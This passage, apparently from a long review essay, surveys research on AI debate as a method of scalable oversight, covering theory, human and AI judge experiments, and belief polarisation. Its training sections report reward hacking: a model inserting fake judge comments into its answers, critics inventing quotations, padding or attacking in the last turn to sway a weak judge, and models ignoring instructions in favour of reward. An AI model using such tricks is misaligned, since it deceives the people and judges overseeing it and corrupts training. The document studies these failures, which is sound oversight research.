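Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. If each part of a ρ-stable argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For the argument that needs all ten parts, ρ is 10, since the conclusion can be certain to fail even when each part has only a 10% chance of being wrong. Their example of a more stable argument is that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 8 studies out of 12 do. A critic has to overturn 2 of the 8 to remove the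 majority. If the critic picks the 2 at random, the conclusion is certain to fail, but each favourable study has only a one in four chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4.

The difference matters for training because the number of debates that developers need before they get a useful signal grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, this is about 64 debates for the drug claim and 1,000 for the ten-part argument. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, she will lose even though she knows it. Instability makes debate less useful, but it does not help dishonest debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most conclusions from noisy evidence will be stable, and that computers can check mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step.

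This is still theory. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The protocol also depends on the same common ground as the prime debate. Before the debate starts, everyone receives the rule for deriving the larger answer from the smaller ones. Prover-estimator debate may stop a liar from hiding a false step in a long argument, but it can't help people who disagree about that rule.

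### Evidence that the judge must weigh together

Many factual questions depend on several pieces of evidence rather than one decisive claim. Whether the lower speed limit caused the drop in injuries may depend on a dozen weak clues, and a debate that follows only one of them could mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater summarise all the evidence and state how confident it is in each point. The opponent can then attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly when the points combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

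Chance events are another problem for debate. Suppose Alice has to describe a typical series of 20 coin tosses and lists 20 heads. Bob can't call any single toss implausible, even though 20 heads in a row happens only about once in a million tries.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* gives exact conditions under which debate finds the truth in a simplified formal model. Debaters take turns revealing one feature of the world at a time, and they cannot lie about it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly. If the answer depends on ten features and each debater has ten turns, the judge reaches the true answer, because the honest debater can reveal all ten features alone.

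With eleven features, the debate can fail completely. For example, a machine might work only if all eleven of its parts are sound, when sound parts are very rare. Suppose this machine does work. The honest debater reveals ten sound parts, while the liar talks about something irrelevant. The judge still expects the eleventh part to be faulty and wrongly concludes that the machine doesn't work, despite reasoning correctly.

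Other questions leave the judge uncertain until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, one unseen switch can always reverse the answer. A dishonest debater can also use up the other side's turns by raising problems that have solutions. In the holiday example, Bob needed a whole turn to explain that he could get a passport quickly. If Alice had raised more objections like this, he might never have discussed Bali.

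Independent pieces of evidence are easier to handle. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. Alice's two best pieces of evidence multiply the odds in her favour by 4 and by 3, and Bob's two best each cut them in half. The judge ends with odds of 3 to 1 in Alice's favour, a probability of 75%, whoever speaks first. But Alice may have ten more pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by 1.2, and no time to present them. If Bob has no more evidence, the full evidence gives her answer a probability of about 95%. A short debate can therefore leave the judge with too little confidence in a case that rests on many small pieces of evidence.

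The model also implies that researchers can detect possible errors without knowing the right answer, by reversing the order of the speakers. Suppose the judge's final probability would be 30% if one debater spoke last and 70% if the other did. Then even perfect play can produce an answer at least 20 percentage points from the truth.

### Does it help if the debaters know different things?

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues that having one model play both sides can eliminate the benefit of debate. Young compares debate with a simpler method, where one model criticises its own answers using a written set of principles.

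In Young's model, K is the best score that the stronger debater could reach alone, and η measures the useful knowledge that only the other debater has. Debate raises the best possible score from K to √(K² + η²). If both debaters know the same things, η is zero and debate adds nothing. If K is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the gain is only about 0.006. Doubling η to 0.2 roughly quadruples the gain, to about 0.025. When η is much larger than K, the gain is almost as large as η.

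Young also finds that rivalry can stop debaters from combining what they know. Suppose an answer that draws on both debaters' knowledge is worth 10 points, and the best answer they can reach without cooperating is worth 7. If each debater earns a bonus of more than 3 points for pressing their own case, the first to speak will take the bonus, and so will the second. Both debaters in this game also benefit from a good final answer, unlike in the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

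These results weaken the case for ordinary debate less than they may seem to, because Young assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly. A perfect judge does not need an opponent to expose lies. Two copies of the same model could still help a judge who makes mistakes, because one copy has a reason to point out what the other is hiding. Young's judge also scores every answer by one fixed standard. Young suggests that later work could combine scores from several standards, but someone would then have to decide how much each standard counts.

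## How well does debate work when the correct answer is known?

The theory assumes that debaters argue as well as anyone could and that the judge always gets the last step right. Experiments on questions with known answers can show how well debate works without these assumptions.

### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to take turns as debaters and judges in debates about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In an average debate, they revealed 3.5% of the story. Judges almost always started close to even odds, so without help they would have been right about half the time.

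When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate over consultancy disappeared. GPT-4 was worse than people at finding useful quotations and answering its opponent, but it was also worse at lying. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, so the judge had less need of an opponent to expose its lies.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked similar questions with stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (LLMs are large language models). In their main comparison, each debater wrote 16 versions of its argument and another model picked the most persuasive one. People and AI models judged the debates.

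| Study | Debaters or consultants | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | 50% (chance) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | 50% (chance) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. We would expect this if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments without changing the models. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later trained debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and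 also found that judges became more accurate.

All the judges in the table could rely on quotations that nobody could fake. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing.

### When the debaters have no secrets

Debate might have helped these judges mainly by passing on information, since a judge who knows nothing about a story may learn something from almost anyone who quotes it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nine sets of questions and AI models in every role. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, everyone saw the same material.

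Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. But judges did best when they could read the article.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably make it more accurate than answering alone. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 was about as accurate either way, with no clear difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself.

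Since real advisers may be right more often than assigned consultants, Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges can do well by agreeing with an adviser who is usually right. On questions with a hidden article, the system chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate.

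But it is a bad strategy for catching the adviser's mistakes. When the AI system had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice after a debate than after a consultancy. This matters for training because a judge who approves a model's mistakes teaches the model to repeat them.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A larger model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A smaller model then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The larger model never had to defend a solution it considered wrong, so consultancy was a fairer comparison than in the earlier studies.

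The problems were 976 programming exercises and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver has to produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden one. A computer could check every solution.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 instead of simply counting correct verdicts. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If three-quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 75% of the time without evaluating any of them, but would score only about 43 out of 100 on macro-F1.

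| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
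| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, and the small changes in the other two could easily be due to chance. The gain in the first row depends partly on the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions improved the judge's performance without a critic, which reduced the gain to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is without a critic, or it has nothing useful to add. In the two pairings that failed, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking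 once it had a critic.

For debate to work, the critic has to be better than the judge at checking solutions. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true of the larger model in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed.

Since both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which condition matters more. In the updated post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics problems and said that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. That explanation could also fit the five pairings, and it will take many more pairings to choose between the explanations.

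When debate worked, it mainly reduced how often judges approved incorrect solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the three successful pairings, reading the whole debate instead of only the opening statements left the judges' verdict unchanged 94–99% of the time.

These judges scored within three points of the critic, so they would have done about as well by copying its verdicts. The reason to have a judge is that we may not be able to trust the critic, but Elasky and colleagues did not really test this. Their critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained it to win. The experiment shows that a well-informed second opinion can help a weaker judge, but it provides less evidence about what happens when that opinion comes from a rival willing to mislead the judge to win.

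### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

To see what rivals do, researchers have to train them. One way is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model scores each attempt instead of human raters. This is much cheaper than paying people, and it can be used on tasks that have no answer key.

The model learns to do whatever raises its score, even by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking.

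A Google DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, tested whether debate reduces reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

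In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge scored it. Her accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Alice had learned to include fake comments from the judge or from Bob, who wasn't taking part, in her solutions. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

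Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% in the debate version, where Bob criticised each solution, compared with 72.6% in the baseline. When the researchers rewarded Alice directly for correct answers, which sets a rough upper limit, she reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and that limit, or 45%.

The two-point improvement is small and comes from only three baseline runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

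I think the results after the peak are more important. With debate, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its highest level instead of falling, and the judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to drop, so they don't know when to stop training. A method that keeps its gains is useful to them even if it is slower, as debate was.

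Kenton and colleagues also tried a much weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Bob took advantage of this by inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply helped the weak judge support almost the same accuracy as the normal judge did without a reply. Elasky and colleagues found that replies added nothing, but their critics were not trained to bluff.

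The models' rewards shaped what they learned more than their instructions did. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she soon learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They also told Bob to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions, but he earned more when Alice lost, so he learned to ignore this and looked for faults in everything.

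### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate can also create new kinds of reward hacking. In early runs, Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of Bob's criticisms. The criticisms kept getting longer, and Bob won nearly every debate because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words, which also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake. They think judge hacking probably happens by default when people train models to debate without such restrictions.

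Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, when they trained a Qwen3 model on competition mathematics with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it would first say a solution seemed correct, then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

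Surprisingly, the proposer's solutions kept improving. Their final accuracy was higher than the consultancy baseline but lower than when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

For example, suppose the critic's objections lead the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. The proposer usually loses, but it still wins four times as often with a correct solution as with an incorrect one. Wells and colleagues compared each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same problem, so training could still favour the better attempts even if the judge was harsh towards all eight.

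A hacked judge may therefore still be good enough for training, but it would be useless for advice because it would usually label a solution incorrect, even when the solution was correct.

We should be cautious about the improvement in accuracy, because the published curves come from one run of each method and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. With a stronger judge, the methods performed about equally well. The judge hacking seems easier to explain, because the critic earned its reward only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and it always had the last word.

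### Does the critic have to be a rival?

If trained critics cause so much trouble, developers might prefer a critic that hasn't been trained to win. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) describes a way to test this without training any models. For each of 28 problems in programming, abstract reasoning and formal mathematics, the researchers had a model write 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. A weaker model scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer picked its most convincing solution from, say, ten random ones, and the critic picked its most damaging criticism in the same way.

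On the programming problems, a proposer that picked the solutions the judge liked best became less accurate, which is a small-scale version of reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed this decline, but it made almost no difference whether the critic chose its most damaging criticism or a random one.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. This may be because Alice can learn tricks that work against a fixed critic during a long training run, whereas choosing the best of a few solutions gives her little chance to discover them. Arcadia Alignment accept that their method might miss this effect, and that they could have missed a small benefit from a better critic because they used so few problems.

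In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob. He became good at telling whether Alice was right when they rewarded him for that alone, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. Bob could recognise a wrong answer long before he could get the judge to agree with him, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. So a debate can fail even when a debater knows the truth and is rewarded for convincing the judge of it.

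### Where the correct answers come from

In all of these experiments, something outside the debate determined which answer was correct. Elasky's programs had to pass a set of tests, and Alice's final answer had to match the one in the answer key. Michael and colleagues scored their judges on their confidence in the answer that the question's author had marked correct. The judges had no other reason to care which side won and began without strong opinions.

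Even so, the debaters thought that 10% of the story questions were completely arguable. The judge could still try to work out what the question's author had in mind. Michael and colleagues point out that this won't work when people bring their own questions to an AI system. The best answer may depend on why they are asking and what they value, so the debaters might have to find this out before choosing sides. A debater might also persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that harms the judge's own interests.

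Researchers could in principle write an answer key for how many injuries the lower speed limit prevented, but to write one for whether the city should keep the limit, they would first have to take one resident's side.

These experiments therefore test debate under favourable conditions. There is one correct answer, the judge is trying to find it, and everyone agrees on how to decide what it is. Debate sometimes struggles even then, but these results don't show how well it would work for people who disagree about values. Kenton and colleagues suspect that on subjective questions an AI judge would find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive or flattering.

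## Can debate bring together judges who read the same evidence differently?

The judges in most of these experiments began without an opinion. An argument that persuades an undecided judge may not bring together two people who already disagree.

Suppose the lower speed limit prevented either all ten injuries or only five. One judge thinks there is an 80% chance that it prevented ten, and another thinks the chance is 20%. During a debate, both learn that injuries stayed the same on similar roads where the limit did not change. They agree that this finding is six times as likely if the limit prevented ten injuries as if it prevented five, because a mild winter would have made the other roads safer too.

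We can use odds to work out how far each judge should move. The first judge starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of ten. The finding multiplies the odds by six, to 24 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. The second judge starts with odds of 1 to 4 and ends at 6 to 4, or 60%. If the debaters then produce a second, independent finding of the same strength, the judges reach about 99% and 90%.

The gap between the two judges' probabilities falls from 60 percentage points to 36 after the first finding and to 9 after the second, although neither judge has adopted the other's outlook. The first judge's odds are still sixteen times the second's, but that difference matters less once the evidence is strong. If the second finding only repeats the first in other words, neither judge should change their estimate again, however new the debater makes it sound.

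### When a judge distrusts the source

Now suppose the evidence comes from the city's traffic office, and each judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the office is honest. An honest office would report good news with a probability of 90% if the limit prevented ten injuries and 15% if it prevented five, so its good news would again be six times as likely if the limit prevented ten. A dishonest office would report good news in either case.

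After a favourable report, the first judge goes from 80% to 87% and the second from 20% to 29%. The first judge now thinks there is a 43% chance that the office is honest, but the second thinks the chance is only 23%, because he did not expect an honest office to report good news. A second favourable report moves them to 88% and 31%. The two reports narrow the gap by only three points, while two trusted findings narrowed it by 51.

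The same report can even move the judges further apart. Suppose the first judge fully trusts the office, while the second thinks it boasts mainly when it has a failure to hide. The second judge therefore considers a favorable report three times as likely if the limit prevented only five injuries. After reading the report, the first judge's confidence rises from 80% to 96%, and the second's falls from 20% to 8%.

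Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people will assign the same probability to an event if they meet certain conditions. They must start with the same probabilities, known as a common prior, and correctly update them on whatever each one learns. Their current probabilities for the event must also be common knowledge, which means that both people know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. The result holds even if the two people have learned different things.

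This theorem might apply to our judges if they once held the same view and then read different reports. Each judge's probability would be a clue to what that judge had read, and they ought to end up agreeing. But if one of them has always expected speed limits to work and the other never has, they don't have a common prior and the theorem doesn't apply. Debaters can't create a common prior by showing both judges the same evidence.

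Psychologists often treated belief polarisation, in which the same evidence drives people further apart, as a sign of bias. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other suggesting that it doesn't. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better, and said they had become more convinced of their original view. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argued that belief polarisation can be rational, because people may have other beliefs that affect what a piece of evidence means, as the second judge did about the traffic office. The students may still have reasoned badly, but we can't conclude that just from the fact that they moved apart.

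Whether debate can bring judges together depends partly on why they read the evidence differently. If a judge distrusts the traffic office, a debater can offer hospital records instead, or argue that the office is honest. If the judge simply likes evidence that agrees with him, better evidence may not help.

### Sceptics and believers judge claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with opposing views of the pandemic. From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They chose 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

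In debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it. Both cited sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy. Judges gave an answer before and after each session. The researchers kept 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions after discarding poor-quality responses.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
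|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline result, an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges, is the difference between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. Debate itself improved their accuracy by 6.9 points. About half of the 15.2 points comes from consultancy making these judges less accurate.

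Among sceptics, debate finished 4.7 points ahead of consultancy. This lead is separate from the 7 points that sceptics gained from debate, and it could easily be due to chance. The paper's text gives p = 0.2, so a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in five even if the two methods worked equally well. The caption of one graph contradicts the text, with p < 0.01 for the same comparison.

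Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy partly because consultants easily talked them out of correct answers. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, while sceptics kept it 60.9% of the time. Perhaps people used to doubting experts have an advantage when half the experts are arguing for something false.

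Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise the performance of people with different beliefs, but the sceptics were only 2.2 points behind the other group before the debates and were still 2.1 points behind afterwards. Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Someone can doubt the official account of the pandemic and still judge correctly whether a cloth mask is worse than a surgical one. The experiment shows that debate can help sceptics, but the initial gap was too small to test whether debate equalises performance.

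Two groups can also be equally accurate without agreeing, because they may be right about different claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, a typical mainstream judge and a typical sceptic would have given the same answer to about 53% of the claims before the debates and 58% after them, so agreement would have risen only slightly despite a fairly large improvement in accuracy.

Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers when the judge's initial confidence was low, but only 33.3% when it was high. We would expect this from the speed-limit calculation, because a good argument can make a judge who is nearly certain of something false much less certain without changing the judge's answer.

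Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. These profiles made the AI judges more accurate. After debates in which the debaters knew the judges' profiles, the AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people. But the profiles did not bring the AI judges' verdicts closer to those of the people they represented. On the same debates, an AI judge with a person's profile agreed with that person 66.1% of the time, while GPT-4o without a profile agreed 67.9% of the time. Developers therefore cannot assume that AI judges with profiles will predict how real sceptics respond to a debate.

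### Judges who start with a false belief

The experiment by Carro and colleagues did have a large gap to close. The researchers chose ten topics in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft, and first asked people what they believed about a topic in general. Some believed, for example, that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound.

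The judges then answered a narrower question, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or merely supported exploratory research. They read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three statements of up to 100 words, and then answered the question again. Each judge read only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect their answers.

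The experiment had five versions and 507 participants. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was among the 92 people who judged a debate alone. Of these, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

The improvement in the debate group is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028), but we should not make too much of it. The group ended with 53 correct answers out of 92, and random guessing would have averaged 46. It had also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

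| General belief about the topic | Number of judges | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

Both groups improved, and the gap between them narrowed from about 42 points to 26. The debates did more than confuse people into guessing, since guessing would have lowered the better-informed group's score towards 50%. But neither group's improvement is statistically significant, and in groups this small the narrowing could also be due to chance.

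The type of disagreement matters too. One debater told the judges that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, entered service in 1976. That fact was enough to correct anyone who thought such aircraft did not exist. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that people would have weak beliefs about them. Their experiment therefore suggests that debate can reduce factual disagreement, but it provides less evidence about people who know the same facts and draw different conclusions.

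A debate would do more to bring people together if it changed their general beliefs as well as their answer to one question. To test whether debates do this, Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people to read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the debate about US policy, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it.

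Carro and colleagues think this shows the benefit carries over to related questions, because these judges ended up about as accurate as those who answered the question they had read about. But the result was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0, corrected for the number of tests), and the scores before and after the debate come from different questions. The benefit may carry over, but this experiment was too small to show it.

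### AI judges sometimes move apart

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several AI judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges probably had little to gain from debate because they already knew many of the answers from their training.

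The researchers then wrote prompts that gave each AI judge a true or false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 responded much like the students who read the research on the death penalty. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started with the true belief, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with the false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief.

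These results may be weak evidence about real beliefs. Each judge had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than reading the evidence with bias.

### Trusting the system too much

A judge may also have a prior belief about the AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that people who oversee a very capable system are likely to assume its answers are right. They may then favour evidence that confirms this assumption, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

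The researchers asked 192 people questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions alone, discussed them with an OpenAI model and then answered again. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. It answered three of the four questions correctly.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. This was a debate with one speech on each side and no replies. Recchia and colleagues hoped it would make them less likely to accept the model's answer without question.

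Debate brought together judges who read the same evidence differently, to some extent. People who had not read both arguments typically multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about five during the experiment, while those who had read both multiplied them by about three. The second group was also more accurate when the model was wrong, though this comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that was not significant. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate.

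Neither group did better than someone who always copied the model, which was right 75% of the time. Hearing both sides can help people resist a mistaken adviser, but they also need to recognize when the adviser is wrong. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, searching online to check a model's answers made people more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong.

Developers could reduce this problem by not telling the judge which answer the system prefers. But the judge may guess it anyway, and hiding it doesn't change the judge's own beliefs about the topic.

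### Competing for a biased judge

Nobody had trained the debaters in these experiments to win, so they had no chance to learn a judge's biases. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained did learn such biases, and its criticisms grew longer and longer.

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why manipulative rewriting is a particular worry for interpretive disagreements. Both debaters worked from the same facts, so the rewriting did not make either suspect more likely to be guilty, and a perfect judge would have ignored it. The human judges did not ignore it, even though they earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. The estimated effects of the four manipulative styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, but the experiment was too small to establish that any single style had an effect.

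We can compare debate to a competitive market. Competition pushes the price of a lollipop down towards the cost of making one. But suppose customers expect three times as much pleasure from each lollipop as they will get. Companies will then make too many lollipops and sell them at an efficient price. No company has to deceive anyone, and a company that made fewer would lose business to its rivals.

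Competition between debaters favours the arguments that best persuade the judge. If the judge is biased, some of those arguments will work because of the bias, and making the debaters more skilful does not solve this problem.

Debate has one advantage over this market, because a debater can gain by showing the judge that the other side is using a trick, while a lollipop company gains nothing by warning customers that they will be disappointed. This helps only if the judge can recognise the trick once someone has pointed it out. If the judge still prefers a long speech full of jargon, an honest debater will have to write one too in order to win.

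Knowing a judge's beliefs might help a dishonest debater find ways to trick that judge. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges with human profiles were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judges' profiles and 77.3% when they didn't, so the information did not favour the dishonest side. But these debaters had not been trained against their judges.

### Would a jury do better?

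Carro and colleagues cite Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) as arguing that a diverse jury might reduce the risk of judge hacking. A trick that fools one juror may not fool the others.

The mathematics of voting gives some support to this idea. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will do worse than a single judge and be right about 35% of the time.

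Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The judges never met, and the researchers counted their answers. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with people. That is only two more groups than the simple majority got right, so it is weak evidence for weighting votes by confidence.

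Voting did little to remove the effect of people's prior beliefs. In groups where most members began with a true general belief, the majority vote rose from 66.7% correct to 83.3%. In groups where most began with a false one, it rose from 19.4% to 41.7%.

Discussion did not help either. In another version of the experiment, small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Carro and colleagues also had people discuss with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and again found no significant improvement.

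A further problem with juries of AI judges is that different models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. Its best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best single judge.

A formula in the paper explains why the jury added so little. If K judges each make mistakes at a rate ε, and r measures how strongly their mistakes are correlated, the variance of the jury's error is

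ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

If the correlation r between three judges' errors is zero, the variance of their average is a third of what it would be for one judge. If r is 0.8, it is still 87%. Adding more judges does not help much when they are all wrong about the same questions. To choose judges who make different mistakes, developers would need to know which questions each one gets wrong, and they don't know this without an answer key.

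Discussion among similar AI judges can also spread mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some copies true beliefs and others false ones, and let them discuss each debate. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges gave up a correct answer more often (25.8% of the time) than they adopted one (17.7%), even though those with true beliefs were more confident on average.

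Panels of different AI models did better. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not raise the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model.

This is encouraging for diverse juries, but Carro and colleagues varied both the personalities and the models of the judges on these panels, so we can't tell which kind of diversity helped. Their debaters also argued for fixed answers and had no chance to learn how the jurors voted. A debater trained against a diverse jury would need to fool only a majority of the jurors.

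## Why would a difference of values defeat debate?

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people with opposing views of COVID-19, using claims that experts had already checked, so each verdict was either right or wrong. Nobody can check verdicts this way when people disagree about what matters. The thesis that debate fails for these people extends Hobbhahn's claim about what the judge and debaters must have in common, though he was thinking mainly of knowledge.

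### What the judge and debaters must share

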